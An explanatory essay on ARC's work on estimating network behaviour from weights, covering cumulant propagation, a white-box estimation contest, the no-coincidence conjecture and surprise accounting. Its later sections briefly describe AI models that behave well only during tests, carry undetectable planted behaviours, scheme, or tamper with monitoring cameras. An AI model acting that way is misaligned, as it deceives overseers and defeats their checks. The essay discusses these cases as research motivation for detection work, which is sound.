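Finding a good heuristic estimator was still an open problem in October 2024. ARC reported that month that it had spent most of the year on a different approach, which builds a statistical model of the values inside a network and uses that model to answer questions about the network.

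### A probability or a best guess

The engineer's 0.7 could be a betting rate, a frequency, the support that known arguments give to a claim, or a forecast that no one with limited computing power could improve on. The first figure for the circuit, 30/64, is an estimate of the frequency of 1s, which is actually 16/64. The 63% for SHA-256 is the correct frequency among functions whose outputs are all drawn at random, but SHA-256 was not produced that way. It is not a frequency over inputs, because the question is about all the inputs together.

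The 30/64 forecast is also easy to improve on, since checking the two values of z₂ takes almost no work. The 63% forecast for SHA-256 seems harder to improve on. Cryptographers have strong reasons to look for patterns in the function, and a large revision would surprise them. But their confidence comes from having failed to find a pattern, and the calculation of 63% doesn't include that evidence.

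These estimates can also be poor betting rates. The heuristic argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, and someone who bet at that rate would risk any sum to win a cent. A sensible bettor would start from the estimate and allow for connections that nobody has noticed.

These probabilities are best understood as the support that the known arguments give to a claim. A good heuristic estimator would supply the missing rule for turning those arguments into numbers. However, Christiano and colleagues don't claim that their six properties are enough to make an estimator reasonable, and one of their methods often gives circuits a "probability" below 0 or above 1. Heuristic estimates are best guesses, and an engineer can judge their accuracy only by checking them against networks whose behaviour is already known.

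## How well estimates made from the weights perform

Random networks are convenient for checking such estimates because a researcher can generate as many as needed and find their true averages by running them billions of times. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC ran this test in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain layered network in which every node takes input from every node in the previous layer. The tested MLPs have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n nodes each, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs.

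The program receives the weights of one particular network and never runs the network on an input. It therefore estimates a quenched average, in which the weights are held fixed. The baseline is random sampling with the same amount of computation.

### From one node to a whole layer

A single ReLU node needs no runs. As in the earlier example, its mean output is |w|/√(2π), where |w| is the length of its weight vector. More generally, if the weighted sum is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then

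mean output = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left.

This is enough to compute the exact mean output of any network with one hidden layer. If the output has weights v₁, …, vₙ, its mean is the sum of each weight times the mean output of its hidden node. In the earlier two-layer example, a typical network's mean was about 0.8 above or below the ensemble average of 0, and calculating the mean from the weights removes that error.

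A second hidden layer makes the problem harder. Its nodes add up ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the sums are only approximately normal. The first-layer outputs are also correlated, because they share the same inputs. Covariance propagation accounts for this by keeping a mean for every node and a covariance for every pair. It first uses the weights to calculate the means and covariances of the next layer's weighted sums, and this step is exact. It then treats those sums as jointly normal to calculate the means and covariances of the ReLU outputs. It repeats these two steps until it reaches the output.

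For example, suppose two second-layer nodes have weighted sums with means of 0.8 and −0.8, each with a standard deviation of 1.17. The author calculates that their mean outputs after ReLU are 0.97 and 0.17. Someone who knew only the ensemble would guess 0.56 for both.

### Cumulants and Hermite polynomials

Covariance propagation discards any departure from the normal curve. *Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 as one candidate for a heuristic estimator, keeps some of it. Cumulants are a series of summary statistics. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is

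E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])],

which measures lopsidedness when all three are the same quantity. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

These departures shrink in wide layers. By the author's calculation, the ReLU of a standard normal variable has a skewness (its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation) of 1.64. The sum of 256 independent copies with equal weights has a skewness of only 0.10.

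Multiplying by the weights is exact for cumulants of every order. The activation function is the difficult step, and here Wu and colleagues use the Hermite polynomials that Dunbar and Aaronson used for correlations between inputs. For a standard normal z,

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

If two standard normal sums have correlation r, this expansion gives the covariance of their ReLU outputs as

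0.25r + 0.080r² + 0.007r⁴ + …

In a wide random network, two different nodes typically have a correlation of around 1/√n, which is about 0.06 for n = 256. At that correlation, the first term alone is within about 2% of the true value. But a node's correlation with itself is 1, where the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.34, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

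Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these variances exactly from one-dimensional integrals and use the first term only for pairs of different nodes. They make the equivalent correction to higher-order cumulants in which a node appears more than once. If the highest order they track, K, is odd, they also keep one number that summarizes order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance.

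Without these adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. The simplest method in the 2022 paper, which tracks only means, is the K = 1 version without the adjustments.

### A saving by a factor of the width

Tracking more orders of cumulants reduces the error but takes more computation, because the cumulants of order K form a table with nᴷ entries. When K is at least 3, Wu and colleagues store the largest table in factored form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

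The main theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. It requires an error tolerance ε that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The theorem shows that some program that never samples has a squared error of at most a constant times ε², averaged over the random choice of weights. This program's running time is at most a constant times n/ε². Sampling to the same accuracy takes about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, so the program is faster by a factor of about n.

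Covariance propagation, the case K = 2, takes about n³ operations, as many as n forward passes through one layer, and has a squared error of about 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs to match that error. At width 256, ignoring constants, covariance propagation takes as much computation as 256 runs and is about as accurate as sampling with 65,536 runs.

The constants matter in practice, but the theorem doesn't give their size. It guarantees that the program does better at sufficiently large widths, but doesn't specify how large. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend it to general activation functions.

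The restriction to fixed depth is more serious. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their experimental results roughly fit this. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the squared error by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

### Results at width 256

To test the method at finite widths, Wu and colleagues used ReLU networks with up to 256 nodes per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They found the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They compared squared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, averaging over all the outputs of networks from five random seeds.

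At width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the factored versions. With four hidden layers, it would have needed between 10 and 100 times as much for most settings. With eight, the factored versions began to perform worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

Cumulant propagation did badly in narrow networks, and tracking more orders sometimes made it worse. Results for GELU and tanh activations were similar to those for ReLU. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which runs the network on inputs spread more evenly than random draws. It improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in shallow networks.

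The comparison counts arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that better software could avoid. When compared by running time, the method often did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody had seriously tried to optimise. That seems a reasonable explanation for a first implementation, but the gains in running time remain to be shown.

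### Probabilities too small to sample

The same method can estimate the probability of a rare output. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a threshold that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. Their networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold as a layer, and they tracked cumulants up to third order. The estimate took about as much computation as sampling with 5,695 runs.

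With about 5,700 runs (N), sampling does worse than always guessing zero when the true probability is below 1/N. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about two in a million. The author calculates that sampling would need more than six million runs to match this error. Cumulant propagation beat every baseline down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

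Departures from the normal curve also matter most for small probabilities. Suppose a node's weighted sum has a skewness of 0.1, and the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above its mean. A normal curve gives a 3.4 in a million chance of crossing the threshold. By the author's calculation, adding the first correction for skewness raises this to 8.5 in a million. If the threshold were at the mean, the same correction would change the probability only from 50% to 49.3%. An estimate can therefore be very accurate for ordinary outputs but wrong by a factor of two or more for rare ones.

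### What the guarantee says about one network

Although the program reads a particular network's weights, its accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights. The guarantee is still much more informative than an ensemble average, because the mean output can vary by any amount from one network to the next, provided that the program's error is small for nearly all of them.

For a randomly initialized network that hasn't been trained, a low average error across the ensemble is good evidence that the estimate is accurate. If the squared error averages A across the ensemble, at most 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100A. An engineer who drew the weights without cherry-picking the seed can therefore be 99% confident that the estimate is off by no more than ten times the root-mean-square error. The odds are probably better than that, since the bound holds even for the worst possible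 distribution of errors.

The guarantee does not cover a network that someone selected or trained, because that network might be one of the exceptions, but random sampling does not have this limitation.

An engineer can use sampling to check an estimate made from the weights. If 10,000 runs give an average five standard errors away from the estimate, the estimate is wrong. But this check is only as precise as the sampling, so it is little help with very small probabilities.

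### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to invite outsiders to do better. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each node in the last layer. The score combines squared error with the share of a computing budget that the program uses. Any method is allowed, including sampling, though ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

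AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks in that phase were 256 nodes wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed about 65,000 forward passes, by the author's calculation.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, gives more detail in a participant's survey written with help from a language model. Several strong entries used quasi-Monte Carlo with inputs from a mathematical construction called a Kerdock set, which spreads their directions very evenly. They also used the weights to save computation, for example by skipping nodes that hardly ever became active in a trial run.

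One team, Puffi, also built an improved cumulant method. In its tests on 30 networks, the method's squared error was 77% lower than that of the ARC method with K = 3 and 48% lower than with K = 4, and it needed about a two-hundredth of the computation that K = 4 did. Its error was still 7.94 times that of Kerdock sampling on the same networks. The team got a better result by combining the cumulant method with sampling. It calculated what the ninth layer's averages should be, compared them with the averages from its sample runs, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This lowered the squared error by 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%). The survey took these figures from the team's own measurements.

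Some entries that never sample the network they are judging were developed using other networks. Puffi fitted the coefficients of its cumulant method on 160 of the contest's public networks. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a program that trains the rule for passing cumulants from one layer to the next. When the program runs, such estimates depend only on the weights, but part of the reason to trust them is the method's record on similar networks.

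For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 nodes wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowers L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the ratio in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues beat sampling. If their conjecture about depth is right, the squared error for K = 3 should fall by a factor of about 500. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person entry that tracked third-order cumulants with a quarter of the budget and stood at around tenth place on the public leaderboard, which suggests that the change helped.

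The competition had no final result by early October 2026. Submissions close on 17 October, and a private test on new networks, not the public leaderboard, will decide the prizes. For random networks as deep as those in the first phase, the evidence favours running the network on well-chosen inputs and using the weights to reduce the computation needed.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's larger ambition is a method for every network, including trained ones. It calls the underlying conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. ARC proposes that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation of the network's structure, such that the estimator does at least as well as sampling when it has the explanation. The explanation can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must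 satisfy

time ≤ constant × (time for 1/ε² runs)
squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output).

It must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

An explanation could satisfy this requirement just by containing the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its squared error, averaged over c, only has to match that of sampling. If c has 100 bits, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for the explanation to list the answer for each.

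ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return only 100/2ⁿ for a network with n yes-or-no inputs, because it has no structural reason to extend that result to the inputs it hasn't tried. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

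That is a demanding standard, and most engineers would bet on 1 long before they had the explanation. The principle is also hard to test because "mechanistic" has not been defined. For example, it is unclear whether a contest entry with coefficients fitted on 160 other networks counts as mechanistic. ARC says its researchers agree well enough on what counts for the principle to guide their work.

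An estimator may still run the network where no structure is left to explain. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 inputs, only the first ten of which affect its output. Purely by chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it should try those and assume that half of the rest give 1. By the author's calculation, its typical error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

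ARC hopes for much larger gains where there is more structure. In its example, a catastrophe requires three one-in-a-million conditions. Someone who knows from the structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them. ARC says this takes roughly three million runs, compared with 10¹⁸ for sampling the catastrophe directly. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take more like 300 million runs in total, by the author's calculation, which is still billions of times fewer than direct sampling.

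### Following the network through training

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". ARC proposes that for every training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, there is an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm would follow the training run and update the explanation as the weights change. If it took as long as training, it would double the computation needed to produce the network.

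Observing the training could also solve the problem of selection. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. There may be no short proof from the weights alone that the average is high, but an explaining algorithm with access to the search could report it. The estimator would have to use that report without verifying it. ARC accepts this because it wants accuracy on average over training seeds, but an unverified report would give little assurance to an outsider who downloads a network from a developer they don't trust.

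Wu and colleagues state the conjecture more boldly. They think mechanistic estimation can match any other procedure if it has access to how the parameters were trained or selected. For example, someone could then estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game. They present random networks only as an early indication of how this might be possible.

### Trained networks

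When ARC announced the contest, it said that making estimates from the weights of trained networks is challenging even for tiny models. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the sums inside them are nearly normally distributed, so a few low-order cumulants capture most of their departure from normality. ARC expects that in trained networks, particular cumulants of much higher order can become important.

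An extreme case is a node that computes the parity of 100 random bits. The parity is independent of any 99 of the bits, so every cumulant that links the node's output to its inputs is zero below order 101. A program that tracked cumulants only up to order four would treat the output as unrelated to the inputs, and it could make large errors in any later layer that depended on their relationship.

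One experiment gives limited evidence that training makes these estimates less accurate. Cumulant estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a training program can adjust the weights to reduce an estimated error without running any examples. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the network moves away from its random start. However, both networks were also very narrow, and the method does badly on narrow networks even without training.

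ARC has suggested giving the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, and updating the advice after each training step. The advice might be a new, more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This would be an ensemble fitted to one network, and it resembles dividing a weight matrix into a learned part and noise. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. If a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, the structure that matters may be in the function's output, which a description of the weights wouldn't capture.

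In 2025, ARC was working on a simpler case: networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Ordinary cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even for these networks, because the output weights could make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC had a way to supply the necessary information as advice, but it had not finished an efficient method for adding up the resulting series.

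For language models, the closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, whose methods Wu and colleagues compare with their own. The study used small trained transformers to test ways of estimating the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling. One method, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare output. The other, importance sampling, was combined with a search for inputs that make the rare output more likely. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but the most accurate estimates came from importance sampling, which runs the model on the inputs found by the search.

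## When treating the unexplained part as random fails

An engineer who can explain only part of a network usually treats the rest as random. Ensemble averages, the division of trained weights into signal and noise, and the presumption of independence all depend on this in some form. The argument for it is that the unexplained part is very unlikely to push the output in a particular direction without a reason, and nobody knows of one.

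Suppose an engineer has explained the main part of a network's calculation, which gives every input a score of 1. The unexplained part adds 10,000 small terms, each +0.001 or −0.001, with signs that vary from input to input. The network outputs yes if the total score is above 0. If the signs behave like coin flips, the sum of the small terms has a standard deviation of 0.1. The output changes to no only if that sum falls ten standard deviations below its average, which by the author's calculation happens on about one input in 10²³.

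Suppose that on one input in a million, 60% of the terms are negative. On those inputs the terms add up to −2, and the network outputs no. It therefore outputs no about 10¹⁷ times as often as the engineer estimated, yet 10,000 random runs would almost certainly miss every such input. The excess of negative terms might be a coincidence, or it might have a reason that the engineer hasn't found.

### Coincidences in mathematics

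The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but nearly all mathematicians believe it. If 3 made up 11% of the first million digits, its count would be 33 standard deviations above the average for random digits, and mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

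Some surprising patterns have explanations of this kind. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Below 100, there are 13 in the first group and 11 in the second. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but their proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

The Hadamard conjecture is a more awkward case. Under the conjecture, for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) reports that researchers at ARC could not find a simple argument for it, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

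Gowers's principle also applies only to outrageous coincidences, so a small one, such as ARC's circuit outputting 1 on 49% of its inputs instead of 50%, may have no explanation.

### A precise version for circuits

The words "outrageous" and "reason" are too vague for anyone to prove or refute the principle. In 2025, Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by the Alignment Research Center, proposed a precise version for one kind of circuit. These circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that no gate gives the same output for two different inputs. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

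A random permutation, which shuffles all 2³ⁿ possible strings, would almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. Treating these chances as independent, the probability that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about 1,024 of the million or so inputs should produce such an output, and the probability that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

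Random circuits have P much more often than random permutations do, because some circuits have it for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros into n ones. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each drawn from the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. The author calculates that, for n = 30, the probability that one layer flips every bit and all the other gates do nothing is at least 10⁻¹²⁴'⁴⁰⁰. The probability that a random permutation has P is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. On these figures, a random circuit that has P is far more likely to have it because of its structure than by chance.

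According to the conjecture, there is always a short way to point out that structure. More exactly, there is a program V, the verifier, that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit and an "advice" string. It meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit that has P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice works like a heuristic argument, so it can be good evidence for P without proving it. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. The same kind of calculation gives such a circuit about a 1/e (37%) chance of having P. The verifier must accept every circuit with P, so if it can't distinguish these from similar circuits without P, it must accept those too.

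### Why the verifier may make mistakes

A verifier that never accepted a circuit without P would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous question in computer science. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every no answer has one. Whether a circuit D ever outputs 1 is a standard NP question, like the one Sälzer and Lange studied for networks.

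ARC shows that recognising P is at least as hard as proving that a circuit never outputs 1. Take a circuit D with n inputs, and build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and changes nothing if D(x) = 1. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V never made a mistake, its advice strings would be short proofs that D never outputs 1. NP and coNP would then be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

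The same connection makes the conjecture hard to refute. If NP and coNP were equal, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP and coNP differ, which nobody has done. ARC also expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P purely by luck.

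The 99% figure may matter less than it seems. Suppose V wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits that lack P. Results about NP-complete problems guarantee a fast program that translates each wrongly accepted circuit into one without P and every other circuit into one with P. A stricter verifier could require advice for both the original circuit and its translation. Circuits with P would still pass, because their translations have P too. A wrongly accepted circuit would pass only if V also wrongly accepted its translation.

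This helps only under the extra assumption that V makes no mistake on at least a fixed share δ of these translations. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ. If δ were a half, seven rounds would reduce an error rate of 1% to less than 0.01%. The assumption is plausible but unproved, and the known upper bound on the verifier's running time grows very quickly with the number of rounds. The error rate never reaches zero, so this wouldn't show that NP equals coNP.

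### Versions that failed

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with n inputs and one output, and the supposedly surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could pass this test without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. The property also wasn't surprising, because under some of the most natural ways to draw a random circuit, most deep circuits give the same output on every input.

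The next attempt used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps much, since an all-zero output may be too rare to find. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. ARC switched to reversible circuits because there is good evidence that random reversible circuits do. ARC would revise the conjecture again if someone found a trivial verifier for the current version.

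Anyone who applies the principle to a network could make a similar mistake. Whether a result is a coincidence depends on what we expect chance to produce, and ARC's first expectation was wrong even for circuits made of random gates.

### From circuits to networks

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random neural networks with tanh activations, whose outputs they had shown to be nearly independent. The networks have n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ possible ±1 inputs makes all n outputs negative. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether this version is true. If the original conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models.

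By the author's calculation, their version needs to be changed because the property isn't rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving n negative outputs, and there are 2ⁿ inputs. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, and no verifier could accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random networks. Reducing the number of outputs to n/2 would lower the probability of the property to about e^(−2^(n/2)). This calculation also assumes full independence, which their theorem doesn't establish.

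A proof of either version would show that short advice exists, but it wouldn't explain any particular network. Finding the advice could take far too long, and ARC acknowledges that a verifier might accept advice that can't naturally be read as describing the circuit's structure.

### Weights that someone selected

Even if every outrageous coincidence has a reason, an engineer may not know it. Training adjusts a network's weights based on their effects on its output, so hidden reasons for patterns are much more likely in a network than in the digits of π. A hidden reason for a pattern in those digits would be surprising, because nobody chose them for their effects.

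Training can adjust the weights by amounts too small to see. It moves them roughly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a network with a billion weights, a change in that direction can be about 1/32,000 the size of a typical random change and affect the error just as much. This may help explain why the layer that Thamm and colleagues trained in the "lazy" regime looked random but still mattered.

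How much a failed search for reasons should reassure an engineer depends on how likely a reason was to begin with. If the search would find an existing reason 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower an initial probability of 1% to 0.1%, but one of 50% only to 9%. For a trained network, 50% seems closer to the right starting point than 1%, at least for patterns that affect its training error. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, under cryptographic assumptions, a developer can build a network with a hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. A failed search would then be almost no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

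### Proofs and worst cases

The engineer could avoid assuming randomness by proving a bound that holds whatever the unexplained part does. In the opening example, the 10,000 small terms add up to −10 at worst, which far outweighs the explained score of 1, so a proof that uses only the size of the terms can't show that the network outputs yes on even one input. If the signs were random, the sum of the terms would usually be within about 0.1 of zero.

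*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, showed this trade-off in a real network. The researchers trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy. The shortest established only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, but the best bound still got weaker as the proofs got shorter.

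The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the looseness of the proved bounds to incidental interactions between parts of the network. Each interaction adds a small error term, and a proof has to allow for the worst value of every term. ARC also made a heuristic estimate of the same transformer's accuracy, roughly following one of the proofs but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

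This is good evidence that those errors mostly cancelled in that network, on average over its inputs. It is weaker evidence about rare inputs, where a few errors in the same direction could change the answer. A proved bound would still hold for those inputs, but ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks. It hopes instead to search for structure thoroughly enough to make a heuristic estimate reliable.

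### Measuring how much is left to explain

A thorough search needs some sign of when to stop. ARC proposes "surprise accounting", which adds up, in bits, how much an explanation assumes and how surprising the behaviour remains given that explanation. The best explanation has the smallest total.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs whose two halves feed into a final OR gate. It outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the final gate is an OR, which outputs 1 three-quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. This observation takes 1 bit to state, since the gate could have been an AND, so the total is about 107 bits. A fuller explanation is that every gate and connection in the lower half is arranged to give the opposite of the upper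 half, so one half always outputs 1. This explanation takes 23 bits to state and leaves no remaining surprise.

An engineer can also use the total to decide whether to keep looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer drew the upper half at random, then fixed everything else to match, which took 23 yes-or-no choices. An explanation that totals 23 bits therefore accounts for all the selection that went into the circuit, and there is no reason to expect a better one. An engineer whose best explanation totals 107 bits would have good reason to continue.

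Applying this to a trained network is harder. Getting the earlier score of at least 90 out of 100 by guessing would be a 56-bit surprise, so the total surprise for an explanation of that score should be no more than the selection that training applied. But an outsider may not know how much selection there was. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million also adds very little to the surprise of a network's average performance, so an explanation could meet this limit without explaining that behaviour.

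### Reasons that lie outside the network

Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raises a different problem, which is that some patterns in a trained network have reasons that lie outside it. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights will reveal why those events happened. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and argues that we have to take them as given when explaining the network.

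It is hard to decide which facts to accept without further explanation. If an engineer accepts "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" as a fact learned from the data, they can't use the explanation to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only during tests. But trying to explain everything could take unlimited work. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A program that looked for the deepest explanation of the model's behaviour might then spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search to what matters.

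An explanation can also be too coarse. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that people monitor through cameras. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains why the diamond is always on screen, but it fits equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

One defender of ARC's approach replied that training already solves a similar problem. A network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general by reducing its training error. A search for explanations could copy those choices, and it wouldn't treat deception as a basic fact unless training had. Matolcsi objected that training explains the data well because it rewards doing so, but a search for explanations would also have to uncover scheming that doesn't affect the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect it either. I think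 this is the harder part of the problem, and the analogy with training doesn't solve it.

A 2026 reply from ARC's side gives up part of the position that Matolcsi criticised. ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, it wants to predict from a chess program's workings how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a number of games would. The explanation would no longer need to include unimportant details, because the estimator could work them out when a question required them.

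On this view, only facts about the training data need to be accepted without explanation, and simpler facts are preferable. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it couldn't be accepted without explanation. According to the reply, ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to include, and it has put off testing this until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. The new position is clearer than the old one but commits ARC to explaining far more.

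No one can yet predict a large language model's behaviour by analysing how it works. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the example of how often GPT-5.6 solves mathematics problems drawn from a simple distribution, which can so far be measured only by running the model. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

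Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of success, though he thinks the work may produce useful techniques. He recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%, counting only success before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
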